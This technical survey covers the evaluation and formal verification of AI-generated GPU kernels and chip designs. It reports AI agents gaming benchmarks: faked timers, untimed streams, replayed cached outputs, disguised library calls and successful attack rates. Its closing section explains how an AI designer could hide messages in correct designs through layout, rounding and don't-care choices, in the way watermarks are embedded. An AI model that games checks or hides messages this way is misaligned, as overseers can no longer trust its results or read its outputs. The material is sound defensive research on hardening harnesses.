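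Adding inputs or tightening the tolerance can lower α for an ordinary faulty kernel, but not for one that bypasses the comparison with the reference. Bypassing it also makes the blind region much larger. A weak test accepts a wrong kernel only if it agrees with the reference on the test inputs, whereas a compromised harness can accept any wrong kernel that contains the exploit.

A harness measures both correctness and speed, and an exploit may corrupt only one measurement. A kernel with a false running time can still compute the right answer, so the correctness result remains informative. But if engineers keep the fastest candidate that passes, a kernel with a false time will usually win, even if it is one of the few wrong kernels that an otherwise good correctness test missed.

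### What the harnesses failed to separate

A kernel that shares a process with the reference may be able to access both the reference program and its answers. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack KernelBench. The benchmark divides the reference's time by the new kernel's time, so slowing the reference down also raises the score. One agent gave the reference useless work before each timed run, and the harness reported a 93,862-fold speedup. Engineers can prevent interference with either the program or its answers by running the reference in a separate process and keeping the answers there.

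A submission can appear faster than it is by running work that the harness's timer doesn't fully measure. A computer's main processor hands work to the GPU and continues without waiting, so harnesses place start and stop markers in the queue of GPU work, called a stream. If a submission puts its work in a different stream, or in a background thread, the GPU can reach the stop marker before the work is finished. The output may still be correct by the time the harness checks it.

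A submission can also replace the harness's timing function. Zhong and colleagues cite a post by the company DeepReinforce, *Hacks and defenses in automatic GPU kernel generation* (2025), for an attack that makes this function always return zero, so that any kernel appears infinitely fast. The harness can wait for all streams to finish before it stops timing, and check that the submission hasn't replaced its timing functions. It is safer to run the timer in a process that the submission can't modify.

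KernelBench compares outputs on five inputs and then times 100 further runs, so a kernel can do the calculation in the first five runs and skip it in the rest. NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* describes several versions of this exploit. Some submissions stored the output from the correctness check and returned copies of it during timing. Others returned a placeholder that did the calculation only when the harness compared it with the reference.

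One case in *SOL-ExecBench* may well have been an accident. GPU software can record a series of operations once and replay it many times, which is faster than launching each operation separately. One submission computed the right answer during recording, but its kernel was not recorded, so the replays were empty and took almost no time. A programmer could easily make this mistake, because the recording uses its own stream and the kernel's software was not set to use it.

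To prevent this, the harness should give the kernel new inputs for every timed run and store them at new memory addresses, so that the kernel can't identify them by address. After the timed runs, the harness should also choose some of them at random and compare their outputs with the reference.

**The new kernel from the library it was meant to replace.** The simplest way to get a correct answer is to let PyTorch produce it. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, found six forms of this while training GPT-5 to write kernels at the company Makora:

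- The program calls the existing library operation and contains no new work.
- It calls the library and passes the result through a kernel that only copies it.
- It runs a kernel that adds zeros or multiplies by ones.
- It runs a real kernel but ignores the result.
- It contains an optimised kernel behind a condition that never lets it run.
- It defines a kernel and never calls it.

Their reward helps explain why a model would call the library, since an undetected call scores higher than a slow kernel the model writes itself. A program that fails the correctness test gets 0. One that passes gets σ(1 + s − 1.8), where s is its speed relative to PyTorch's compiler and σ is a curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A library call often roughly matches the compiler's speed, which gives σ(0.2), or about 0.55. A newly written kernel that is correct but half as fast as the compiler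 gets σ(−0.3), or about 0.43.

In these six cases the library does the calculation, so the answers are as reliable as the library's. Such kernels mislead anyone measuring or training the ability to write kernels, but they would do little harm in a running model. *Dr. Kernel*, a 2026 study of reinforcement learning for kernels, describes a related problem it calls "lazy optimization", in which a model achieves trivial correctness instead of a meaningful speedup.

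### How often it happens

The best public count comes from *SOL-ExecBench*, a set of 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. NVIDIA ran an agentic optimiser on all the problems, and the harness rejected 589 of its submissions, or 14.5%, which implies a total of about 4,060.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing with lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% | Tighter tolerances |
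| Replacing timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Checking the functions' memory addresses before and after |
| Moving work to an untimed stream | 100 | 2.5% | Allowing only one stream |
| Storing an output and returning it again | 67 | 1.6% | Copied inputs at changing addresses, review by a language model |
| Other kinds together | 29 | 0.7% | Counting threads, repeated random trials, review by a language model |

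The last row is the remainder, assuming NVIDIA counted each submission once. It includes submissions that hid work in background threads or parallel tasks, and kernels that stopped calculating after the first successful check.

Precision downgrades are the largest class, but they don't interfere with the harness. The kernel calculates less accurately and the harness measures it properly, so they belong with the tolerance problems in the previous section. NVIDIA permits lower precision inside a kernel if the input and output formats match the task's and the result meets a tight tolerance. Excluding precision downgrades leaves 330 submissions, or about 8.1%.

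An exploit rate of 8.1% matters when engineers pick the fastest of several candidates, because an undetected exploit would probably have the best score. If each candidate independently had that chance of being an exploit, a batch of ten would contain at least one about 57% of the time (1 − 0.919¹⁰). NVIDIA's agents could build on each other's earlier solutions, so real submissions are not independent, and an exploit that got through once could spread.

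The count includes only the exploits that NVIDIA detected. It also comes from a single optimiser that was working on speed and had not been told to cheat. When Zhong and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to attack the ordinary KernelBench harness and gave them no hints, 76% of Gemini's attempts and 61% of Claude's succeeded.

### Separate processes and fresh inputs

The *SOL-ExecBench* harness runs each submission in its own process, so one submission can't corrupt the evaluation of the next. It prepares the reference's outputs and running times outside that process. Before each timed run, it copies the inputs to new addresses and clears the GPU's cache, a small, fast memory that may still hold data from the previous run.

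The harness rules out some legitimate kernels because it forbids using several streams to do work in parallel. NVIDIA considers the restriction acceptable for kernels for large language models, which usually gain little from extra streams. The company reports only the combined number of rejections, so it is hard to tell how much each defence contributed.

A stricter harness would let only data leave the kernel's process. It would send inputs to one machine, receive the outputs as plain numbers, and compare them on a second machine that never runs the submission's code. The kernel could still return wrong numbers, but it could no longer alter the comparison or read the reference answers. For exact matrix multiplication, the second machine could use Freivalds's check, choosing its random values after the result arrives. Engineers would still have to choose good inputs and tolerances.

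This arrangement wouldn't protect speed measurements. The outside machine can measure the total time from request to answer, but that includes moving the data, which may take longer than running the kernel itself. Engineers could reduce the problem by asking for many runs on different inputs and dividing the total time by the number of runs.

### Reading the code

Tehrani and colleagues use static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to check that a submission contains a kernel and can reach it. Their software starts where PyTorch enters the program, collects every function name mentioned there, and follows those names into further functions until it finds nothing new. If it never reaches a kernel, the reward is 0.

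This catches a program that has no kernel of its own and one that defines a kernel but contains no call to it. The other four forms in the list should pass, because a kernel's name appears somewhere along the path, even when a condition prevents the kernel from ever running. A second check therefore has to consider what the code does.

Tehrani and colleagues use GPT-5 as a judge to detect exploits. Its prompt lists the known exploits and includes a label for unfamiliar ones. But GPT-5 is also the model they were training to write kernels, so the judge may miss the same things as the writer. When their evaluation tool detects an exploit, it tells the writer how it was detected and how to avoid the problem. This helps an honest model correct itself, but it would also help a dishonest one learn what the judge detects. At the time of the paper, models used the tool only after training, so these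 explanations had not yet affected the model's weights.

Judges also disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues gave two judges the reference, the kernel's code and its measured gains in speed and memory, and let them answer "uncertain", but the judges still disagreed about dozens of kernels. A judge that reads source code also can't assess a kernel that isn't in the source. NVIDIA found submissions that contained finished machine code disguised as text, which kept the kernel out of the source a reviewer would read.

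### Physical speed limits

Comparing a kernel's measured time with hardware limits, which would have exposed the ReLU shortcut, also detects false times, however the exploit works. The Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 bf16 numbers on an H100 GPU. This takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations and moves about 96 megabytes of data. At the chip's advertised peak rates, the arithmetic takes at least 0.14 milliseconds and the data transfer about 0.03. The two can overlap, so the minimum total time is the larger figure, 0.14 milliseconds. Any kernel that appears to finish in 0.05 milliseconds must have skipped work, hidden it or changed the calculation.

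A kernel can change the calculation without cheating. If one of the two matrices is diagonal, for example, a kernel can scale the rows of the other with about 17 million multiplications instead of 137 billion operations. It only has to read one full matrix and write another, which takes about 0.02 milliseconds. A legitimate kernel can therefore run seven times as fast as a limit calculated from the reference program.

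NVIDIA's tool for calculating such limits has this weakness because it uses the shapes of the matrices but not their values. *SOL-ExecBench* therefore treats a kernel that appears impossibly fast as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the limit. Problem designers can also leave shortcuts by accident. Before releasing the benchmark, NVIDIA ran its optimiser on every candidate problem and removed those in which an ambiguous definition allowed a high speedup without a better kernel.

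### Testing inside a serving system

Engineers can test whether a kernel makes a language model faster by installing it and measuring the model. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this with 31 tasks based on changes that developers had made to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two programs that serve language models to users. The generated kernel replaces the original inside the full system. After running the kernel's unit tests, the harness measures the model's accuracy on a common benchmark and how long a user waits for the first token and each later one.

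A separate program sends the requests and measures how long each answer takes. If a kernel hides its work in another stream, the user still waits for it or gets a wrong answer. Returning stored outputs also soon fails, because the model calls the kernel thousands of times with changing data. Huang and colleagues argue convincingly that this setup makes the known exploits much harder, but they did not test the claim with deliberate attacks.

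Their results do show how much ordinary kernel tests can miss. Averaged over five models or model settings, including GPT-5.4, the generated code passed all unit tests on 43% of tasks but succeeded overall on only 19%. Success also required that the model using the code stay accurate and run at no less than 98% of the speed of the developers' version. Fewer than half of the kernels that passed the unit tests preserved accuracy.

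In one case, which involved no exploit, the kernel added partial sums in an order that varied from run to run and rounded them differently from the original. The tiny errors accumulated over dozens of layers and thousands of tokens, and the model scored lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A full-system test can catch such a fault because it measures the harm directly, so no one has to decide in advance how much rounding error is acceptable.

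The same test would probably miss a fault that appears only on a rare input. A benchmark score averages over many questions, so one changed answer may be lost in normal variation. The kernel still runs inside the serving program, where it can affect the rest of that process. Full-system tests are a good addition to kernel tests but can't replace them.

### Rounds of attack and repair

Most of these defences came after someone discovered an exploit. Zhong and colleagues tried to automate the discovery. In each round, one AI agent attacks the harness and another repairs it, and the repair becomes permanent only if a legitimate solution passes. The attacker can read the harness's source code. Repairs made for one task go into a shared collection for the others. Both agents used Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model than the ones in the final test.

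They ran this process on 100 KernelBench tasks for about a day. For the final test, they took 15 exploit strategies from public reports, including those on CUDA-L1, Kevin and DeepReinforce's attacks. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn these strategies into 133 attacks on one matrix multiplication task, and also collected 49 attacks without hints and 49 legitimate kernels.

| Harness | Attacks with hints that succeeded | Attacks without hints that succeeded | Honest kernels accepted |
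|---|---|---|---|
| Original KernelBench | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Attacker could not read the code, repairs not shared | 52% | 20% | 98% |
| Attacker could not read the code, repairs shared | 6% | 0% | 98% |
| Attacker could read the code, repairs not shared | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Both advantages, as the agents left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both advantages, after relaxing two repairs | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The agents' final harness blocked every attack, but it also rejected every honest kernel because the repairs had disabled PyTorch's standard way of loading custom CUDA code. Nobody noticed during the run because the "legitimate solution" in each round was the PyTorch reference, which loads no custom code. In one round, an agent tested a custom kernel unprompted and fixed the problem, but later rounds copied the faulty repair back from the shared collection. Zhong and colleagues finally showed the failures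 to the repair agent and had it relax the two repairs responsible.

The final 0% means only that no attack reached a reported speedup of at least 12 times, so a kernel that faked a threefold speedup would count as blocked. The team also collected the attacks once and replayed the same kernels against each version of the harness, so the attackers could not study the repaired version and try again.

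The method was less effective where tasks had less in common. On 77 varied tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests agents on general computer work, attacks without hints succeeded 17% of the time, down from 39%. The share of legitimate solutions that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. KernelBench is easier to protect because all 100 tasks use the same harness, so one good repair protects them all. Even there, the attacker that could read the code was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds.

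## Proving kernels correct

A harness tests a kernel by running it and can try only some of the possible inputs. A proof works from the kernel's code and can cover every input, so a designer gains nothing by predicting the test data. Chip makers have used such proofs for years, but the methods for AI-written GPU kernels are recent, and none covers everything engineers would want to know.

### Four numbers and two kernels

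A GPU runs a kernel as many threads, often thousands, which execute the same code on different data. The threads are grouped into blocks, and threads in the same block can exchange results through shared memory. They can run in any order unless the code contains a barrier, a point where threads wait for each other.

Suppose kernel A uses one thread to add four numbers from left to right:

((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃

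Kernel B uses two threads. Thread 0 stores x₀ + x₂ in slot 0 of shared memory while thread 1 stores x₁ + x₃ in slot 1. After a barrier, thread 0 adds the two slots:

(x₀ + x₂) + (x₁ + x₃)

Before replacing A with B, engineers would want to prove three things:

- **Memory safety:** every thread reads and writes only memory that belongs to the kernel's data. If someone launches B with three threads, thread 2 tries to read x₄, which doesn't exist.
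- **Freedom from data races:** two threads never access the same location, with at least one of them writing, unless a barrier separates the accesses. Without its barrier, B could read slot 1 before thread 1 has filled it.
- **Agreement:** B gives the same result as A for all inputs.

Agreement depends on the kind of arithmetic. Over the real numbers, the two sums are always equal. In 32-bit floating point, they can differ:

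Kernel A: ((16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Kernel B: (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + (1 + 1) = 2

The exact answer is 2. Kernel A loses a 1 because the format cannot hold 16,777,217.

### Volta and real arithmetic

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, a tool for proving that two kernels agree over the real numbers. The user supplies both kernels in PTX, the lowest-level GPU code that NVIDIA documents, along with the number of threads and the sizes of the inputs and outputs.

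Volta runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers. It follows one thread until that thread reaches a barrier, then moves to the next, and records which locations each thread reads and writes. If two accesses conflict with no barrier between them, it reports a race. For kernel B, the final expression is (x₀ + x₂) + (x₁ + x₃).

The threads could have run in many other orders, but Volta needs to try only one. Driscoll and colleagues prove that every order leads to the same expressions unless the kernel has a race or a deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever. They checked the central step of the proof in Agda, a program for verifying mathematical proofs.

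Volta then has to decide whether the two kernels' expressions are equal. For sums and products, it multiplies everything out and compares the coefficients. Attention also needs exponentials, so Volta subtracts one output from the other and arranges the difference as

p₁(x)e^h₁(x) + p₂(x)e^h₂(x) + … + pₘ(x)e^hₘ(x)

where the p's and h's are polynomials and no two exponents are the same. Driscoll and colleagues prove that this total is zero for every x only if every p is zero. With one variable, the idea is to divide by the fastest-growing exponential. As x grows, all the other terms shrink to zero, so the polynomial that remains must shrink to zero too, and only the zero polynomial does that. Removing that term and repeating the argument deals with the rest.

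The method is sound over the real numbers. It is also complete for a defined class of kernels, meaning it finds a proof whenever two kernels in the class are equal. The sizes, memory addresses and branches of these kernels must not depend on the data. Most matrix multiplication and attention kernels qualify, but kernels that sort numbers to choose experts in a mixture-of-experts layer do not. The completeness proof also does not cover nested exponentials, and the tool does not yet support square roots or the asynchronous copying that many fast kernels use.

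Driscoll and colleagues report 26 successful comparisons, each taking less than three minutes. The kernels compared include three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code and a convolution kernel that a language model had optimised over 13 rounds. Volta also rejected three kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial because they had races. These kernels relied on groups of 32 threads executing in step, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees.

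### What a proof over the reals accepts

Volta would prove kernels A and B equal, even though one can return 1 when the other returns 2 for the same input. Driscoll and colleagues accept this discrepancy because almost every optimised kernel changes the order of addition, so a verifier that required identical floating-point results would reject nearly all of them.

Proofs that use real arithmetic can also miss larger errors. A softmax kernel has to subtract the largest number in each row to keep its exponentials within range. Over the reals, this divides the numerator and denominator of each fraction by the same amount, so the result doesn't change. Volta can therefore prove that a kernel without the subtraction is equivalent to one with it, even though the kernel without it returns invalid values when an input reaches 89.

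Volta also treats a conversion between number formats as if it changed nothing, so a designer could store every intermediate result in 16 bits and still pass.

Driscoll and colleagues left a simpler gap in their evaluation by comparing only the first thread block of each kernel and assuming that the other blocks behave the same way. A kernel that computed the first block correctly and wrote zeros everywhere else would have passed. Checking every block would close this gap, but one of the matrix multiplications has 4,096 blocks. At about two minutes each, checking them all would take about six days on one processor core, though engineers could split the work across many machines.

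### Permissions for every thread

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on memory safety and data races. A language model annotates a finished kernel, and then VerCors, an existing verifier for parallel programs, tries to prove the kernel safe.

The annotations give each thread permissions. A full permission of 1 lets a thread write to a location, and any smaller fraction only lets it read. The permissions for one location never add up to more than 1, so no other thread can read a location while one thread may write to it. In kernel B, thread 0 starts with full permission for slot 0 and thread 1 with full permission for slot 1. At the barrier, thread 1 transfers its permission to thread 0. Without the barrier, thread 0 never gets permission to read slot 1, and the proof fails.

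The annotations also include preconditions for launching the kernel safely. For B, one precondition would be that exactly two threads run. VerCors can then prove safety for every launch that meets the preconditions, often for many input sizes at once.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested ProofWright on kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for the 100 single-operation problems in KernelBench. It proved 74 safe, taking about three minutes per kernel on average. For another 17, the underlying solver was unstable, so small, irrelevant changes decided whether a proof succeeded. One of these kernels was correct, and it passed verification after people limited the facts the solver had to consider. For the other nine, the model did not find suitable annotations. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that a kernel is unsafe.

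The model needed a lot of help. It verified no kernels without notes on VerCors or a guide that it built from earlier proofs. When it had the notes and ten worked examples but no guide, it verified 13.

A kernel written by GPT-4.1 shows why preconditions matter. It processes numbers in groups of four and handles any leftovers separately. Chatterjee and colleagues found that several blocks could write the same leftover results, a race that repeated tests and NVIDIA's race detector had missed. In the code printed in their paper, this can happen only if a block has one or two threads, far fewer than usual, and the threads would write the same values anyway. The race is unlikely to do harm, but to prove the kernel correct, engineers would have to state the smallest block size they intend to use.

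ProofWright proved full agreement with PyTorch for only 14 of the 100 kernels, all simple ones in which each thread computes one output from its own input. For each of three loss functions, it proved the first of two kernels correct but not the second, which adds up the results. It might therefore prove that kernel B is safe, but probably not that B returns the right sum. The agreement proofs also treat the data as integers or real numbers, so, like Volta, they don't account for rounding.

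### Proofs in floating point

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, prove that a kernel agrees with a PyTorch program in 32-bit floating point. Fixed software translates the PyTorch program into a specification in Lean. A language model writes the kernel, and a second piece of fixed software translates the kernel into Lean. A solver then tries to prove that the two Lean versions agree. If it fails, another AI agent has five minutes to complete the proof or explain what is wrong with the kernel. VerCors separately checks the kernel for memory safety errors and races. The model gets up to five rounds to produce a kernel that passes both checks.

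Exponentials are difficult because the floating-point standard doesn't require hardware to round them in one particular way. Browne and colleagues leave the exponential uninterpreted, so Lean treats it as an unknown function that always gives the same output for the same input. The sigmoid function, for example, is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If the kernel and the specification apply exp to the same number and then do the same addition and division, their results agree whatever exp does. This assumes that both use the same exp, which may not hold if PyTorch runs on a CPU and the kernel on a GPU. When the GPT model replaced exp with a faster approximation, Lean treated the approximation as a different function and the proof failed.

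They tried 30 KernelBench problems that their translators could handle:

| Model | Agreement proved in Lean | Safety proved in VerCors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

The runs took about nine hours for Opus 5 and 14 for the GPT model, without a GPU. Each model had only one run, so the difference is uncertain. Safety was the harder part for matrix multiplication, where the annotations have to describe complicated memory accesses.

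The proofs revealed a discrepancy in a ReLU that Opus 5 had written as part of a larger kernel. Floating-point numbers include a negative zero. The kernel replaced a number with zero only if it was less than zero. Negative zero is not less than zero, so the kernel returned it unchanged, but the specification requires ordinary zero. Neither a tolerance test nor a proof over the reals would detect this. The difference rarely matters, but dividing 1 by the two zeros gives infinities with opposite signs. Opus 5 corrected the kernel after an intermediate version that was right on every input but that the prover could not match to the specification.

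In a second case, Lean may have rejected a softmax whose final outputs were acceptable. The GPT model's softmax found the largest number in a row with a function that ignores invalid values, while the specification passes them on, and Lean rejected all five attempts. With a real exponential, however, an invalid input also makes the row's total invalid, so every output in that row is invalid in both versions. The proof can't use this fact because it leaves the exponential uninterpreted.

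The order of addition is part of the specification. If the specification adds from left to right, kernel B fails, even though B gave the exact answer in the example and A did not. Fixing the order is a serious restriction for anyone trying to produce fast kernels, which Browne and colleagues say they were not. PyTorch's own GPU library may also add in a different order from the Lean specification. If so, a proven kernel will not match PyTorch's output bit for bit.

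Engineers could instead prove agreement over the real numbers and bound the rounding error separately, much as Shi's numoracle does for individual runs. Driscoll and colleagues doubt that this would help much when the proof must cover all inputs, because the worst-case error is huge for contrived inputs and engineers can learn little from it about ordinary ones.

### One output for every input

Differential testing takes one input and compares every output. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, reverse this. Their tool, Dirigo, takes one position in the output and tries to prove it correct for every input. If A(x)[ℓ] is the number that program A writes at position ℓ for input x, full agreement means

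for all ℓ and all x: A(x)[ℓ] = B(x)[ℓ]

Dirigo takes one output position ℓ and works backwards to the inputs that affect it. Because the sizes are fixed, the memory addresses become ordinary numbers. This leaves a formula over the reals, and a solver either proves it or returns an input for which the programs differ. Dirigo can then move to the next position. Unlike Volta, it can compare a kernel with PyTorch operations and handle programs that mix the two.

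An example from Biberstein and colleagues shows why a solver can catch errors that random inputs miss. A generated kernel should have added 64 numbers, but a loop stopped one step early and the kernel added only 32. The program then applied GELU, a function that is almost zero for strongly negative inputs. With the benchmark's usual inputs, the full and half sums were both strongly negative, so GELU returned almost zero for either one. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the largest difference was 0.0005, well within the tolerance of 0.01. The solver could choose inputs with positive sums, which make the error obvious.

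Biberstein and colleagues ran Dirigo on 6,988 programs from Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, all of which had passed differential testing on short chains of operations. It found 600 faulty programs, or 8.6%. In 374 it found races, accesses outside the kernel's memory or similar violations. The other 226 computed the wrong result, and they confirmed each one by running the original program on the input the solver had found. Many programs were near-copies of each other, so the 600 cover 68 different tasks. Dirigo timed out on 1,175 programs and could not handle another 1,872.

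Dirigo proved at least five output positions correct in each of the remaining 3,341 programs and found no fault. This is good evidence against ordinary mistakes, which tend to affect many outputs. Of the 226 wrong computations, 218 showed up at the first position Dirigo checked. A deliberate fault, however, could affect a single position among millions. Dirigo first checks the corners of the output and each branch that depends on the thread number, so it might still catch a careless saboteur. But a designer could perhaps hide the fault in arithmetic on the thread number instead of a branch.

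The only way to rule this out is to check every position, which Biberstein and colleagues did for 1,646 programs. They estimate that checking would take less than an hour on 40 processor threads for 58% of the programs without a known fault, but up to seven years for some.

| Method | Arithmetic | Proved in its evaluation | Cost | Kernel B against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | Reals | Agreement in 26 comparisons | Under 3 minutes for one block | Accepts |
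| ProofWright | Integers or reals | Safety for 74 of 100, agreement for 14 | About 3 minutes per kernel | Could prove safety only |
| Lean and VerCors | 32-bit floating point | Both for 22 of 30 with Opus 5 | About 9 hours for all 30 | Rejects because the order differs |
| Dirigo | Reals | Every output for 1,646 of 6,988 | Under an hour to an estimated 7 years | Accepts |

### Why circuits are easier

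A circuit has a fixed number of wires, but engineers may want a kernel to work for inputs of any length. To avoid this difficulty, Volta and Dirigo fix the input sizes, so a proof for a matrix with 4,096 rows does not cover one with 4,100.

Circuits also do many things at once, but a clock determines when their registers change. GPU threads have no such common schedule, so a proof has to cover every order in which they might run. The faulty GELU program above launches about two million threads.

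Rounding is less of a problem for circuits because engineers usually expect a new circuit to match the old one bit for bit, as a SAT-based equivalence proof requires. For kernels, they have to choose between a proof that ignores rounding and one that rules out most of the useful changes to the order of addition.

Kernel engineers also lack access to much of the software they rely on. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, is closed-source, so a verifier has to replace a call to it with the mathematical definition of matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's software also translates PTX into the machine code that the GPU runs, and a proof about the PTX would not reveal an error in that translation.

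### What engineers still have to trust

Each of these proofs depends on a model of the GPU. Driscoll and colleagues found that some NVIDIA GPUs return zeros when threads read slightly past the end of a shared array, and that NVIDIA's checking tool did not report these reads. Volta treats such a read as an error, which is safer because a model that assumed zeros could accept code that fails on future chips.

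The translation into the prover can also be wrong. Browne and colleagues' translator turns a parallel kernel into a sequential program and assumes that the kernel has no races. This assumption is justified only if VerCors proves that the original kernel is race-free, which it did not do for seven of Opus 5's 30 problems. Their pipeline also accepts the solver's answers without the kind of certificates that exist for circuit proofs.

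Many exploits of evaluation harnesses worked through the program that launches the kernel. Volta and the Lean proofs cover only the kernel, so engineers should write the launching code themselves. Dirigo follows the whole program by running it and recording what happens. A malicious program might detect the recording and behave differently, so the recorder needs the same protection as a test harness.

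A kernel proof assumes that the chip behaves as the proof's hardware model describes. If an AI system also designed the chip, that assumption needs separate proofs about the chip's circuits.

### When the designer writes the proof

In both ProofWright and the Lean pipeline, language models write parts of the proof as well as the kernel. This can be safe because a separate program checks each step and, if it is sound, rejects every false proof. Browne and colleagues also make sure that a completed Lean proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so that an agent cannot assume the result it needs.

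A proof can pass the checker even if the statement it proves is not worth proving. For example, a designer could state that kernels A and B agree in floating point whenever all four inputs are zero. This is true and easy to prove, but anyone who read only "verified" might think the two kernels were interchangeable.

In one example printed in ProofWright, the kernel and the contract it has to satisfy contain the same error. ReLU equals (x + |x|)/2, but both use x + |x|/2, which gives 3 instead of 2 for an input of 2, and −1 instead of 0 for −2. VerCors can still prove the match because the kernel does exactly what its contract requires. This may just be a printing error, since Chatterjee and colleagues report that they compared the contracts with the original specifications by hand. Their claim that the system will never verify an incorrect program depends on that manual check. Running the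 kernel once against PyTorch would have exposed the error, which is a good reason to keep testing kernels that have a proof.

The Lean pipeline gives the designer less control, because fixed software derives the required result from the PyTorch program. But the model still writes the safety preconditions. Browne and colleagues tell it to make them as weak as it reasonably can, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee it will. A designer could require that the input length be a multiple of 128 and leave the kernel unsafe for every other length. Engineers can prevent this by deciding before the designer starts work which sizes the proof must cover, and by having the launching code check each precondition before running the kernel.

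## What a correct design can still differ in

A perfect functional check would accept a circuit or kernel only if it gave the right result for every allowed input. The AI designer would still have many choices, because many designs compute the same function. It could use that freedom to leak data or hide a message in a design that never gives a wrong result.

| Feature | Two designs that could both pass | Why the difference may matter |
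|---|---|---|
| Timing | One divider always takes 32 ticks, the other finishes early for small numbers | The waiting time reveals something about the numbers |
| Power | Two adders switch different numbers of gates for the same sum | Someone who measures the power may learn what the chip is adding |
| Memory use | One kernel clears its working memory, the other leaves its intermediate values there | The next program may be able to read them |
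| Excluded inputs | Two circuits differ only on inputs that should never arrive | The difference appears if one arrives anyway |
| Layout | Two neighbouring gates swap places | The arrangement can carry a message |
| Rounding | Two kernels return different values within the permitted region | A secret can decide which value the kernel returns |

Engineers call an input that should never arrive a "don't care". For example, a circuit might receive a decimal digit as four bits and have to output 1 if the digit is 8 or 9. Four bits can also represent 10 to 15, which are not digits. If these never arrive, the circuit can output the highest bit directly and needs no gates. If the engineers require an output of 0 for 10 to 15, the circuit must also check that the two middle bits are 0.

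The designer can choose 0 or 1 for each of the six excluded inputs, so 2^6 = 64 different functions satisfy the specification. The choice has no effect unless a software error or an attacker sends the circuit one of those inputs, such as 13. Hardware security researchers have shown that unspecified behaviour like this can contain unwanted logic.

### Counting the freedom in bits

A choice among N accepted designs can carry up to log₂ N bits, because each design can stand for a different message. A choice among the 64 functions above carries up to 6 bits. A large design with 1,000 places that each have two equivalent forms has 2^1000 versions, so choosing one can carry up to 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of plain text.

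The functional check has ruled out wrong computation, so a message in the layout matters only if someone reads it. In self-referential co-design, the reader could be a later AI system asked to improve the old netlist. The two systems would also need a shared code, which may be easier to arrange if one was trained from the other.

Stricter requirements reduce the designer's bits of choice slowly. If engineers add a speed requirement that rejects 99.9% of the 2^1000 versions, the designer loses only about ten of its 1,000 bits. To remove most of them, the engineers would have to accept fewer than one in 2^500 of the correct designs.

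A chip's layout is fixed once the chip is made, but a design with several acceptable outputs can return a different one on each run. A kernel that returns a million numbers, each with two acceptable roundings, could carry up to a million bits of information per run.

### Signatures hidden in circuits

Engineers have openly used this freedom to watermark their designs since the 1990s. A company that sells circuit designs may want to prove later that a copy is its own, so it embeds a pattern of choices that is unlikely to arise by chance. *Constraint-Based Watermarking Techniques for Design IP Protection* (Kahng, 2001) lists eight requirements for a watermark, including correct function, minimal overhead and invisibility. A designer with something to hide would also want these three properties.

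In *Watermarking Techniques for Intellectual Property Protection*, Kahng, Lach and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a small logic puzzle with 14 true-or-false variables and 556 solutions. They turned every three letters of a signature into an extra condition, so "cat" became "u₂ is true, or u₁ is true, or u₁₀ is false". A signature with the paper's title and the name of their laboratory added 38 conditions, and only two of the 556 solutions satisfied them all. Both solve the original puzzle as well as any other solution does, but an unsigned solution would satisfy those conditions only once in 278 times. The signature therefore used about 8 of the 9 bits available.

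Kahng and Liu (2026), in *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection*, watermarked whole chip layouts. In the simplest of their three methods, the order of two neighbouring cells (small groups of gates) in the same row encodes one bit. The bit is 0 if cell A is to the left of cell B and 1 otherwise. A secret key determines which cells carry marks and what order they go in. The software skips swaps that would lengthen the wires or delay a signal too much.

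They also marked the clock network by setting whether selected buffers drive an odd or even number of registers. In four of their eight test designs, they marked the wiring too, by discouraging selected wires from running against the preferred direction of their layer. The average over thousands of wires is strong evidence of the mark, though a single wire is weak evidence.

Other methods hide the mark elsewhere. The method in *ICMarks* (2024) keeps selected cells within a chosen region of the chip. Koushanfar and Hong marked designs during behavioural synthesis, in which software turns an algorithm into RTL.

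| Method | Amount of information or evidence | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kahng and colleagues: settings of unused outputs in a reconfigurable chip | Up to 2,457 bits | No effect on area, speed or power |
| Koushanfar and Hong: behavioural synthesis | Chance of a match below 1 in 10^102, equivalent to about 339 bits | No extra registers |
| *ICMarks*: regions for selected cells | 50 bits | No increase in wire length |
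| Kahng and Liu: cell order and clock network | 73 to 194 marks per design | Wire length and power change by less than 1%, including the wiring marks |

These effects depend on the method and the design. In the *ICMarks* tests, an older method based on the row numbers of cells made the wires about 2% longer. Kahng and Liu tried the same method on their own designs, and it lengthened the wires by at most about 0.2%.

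Kahng and Liu's marks are few for designs of about 60,000 to 224,000 cells. These methods therefore can't store a bit at every gate without noticeably reducing the chip's quality. But in half of the designs, cell order and the clock network alone could hold a 128-bit encryption key. A designer that accepted a slight loss of quality could presumably store more.

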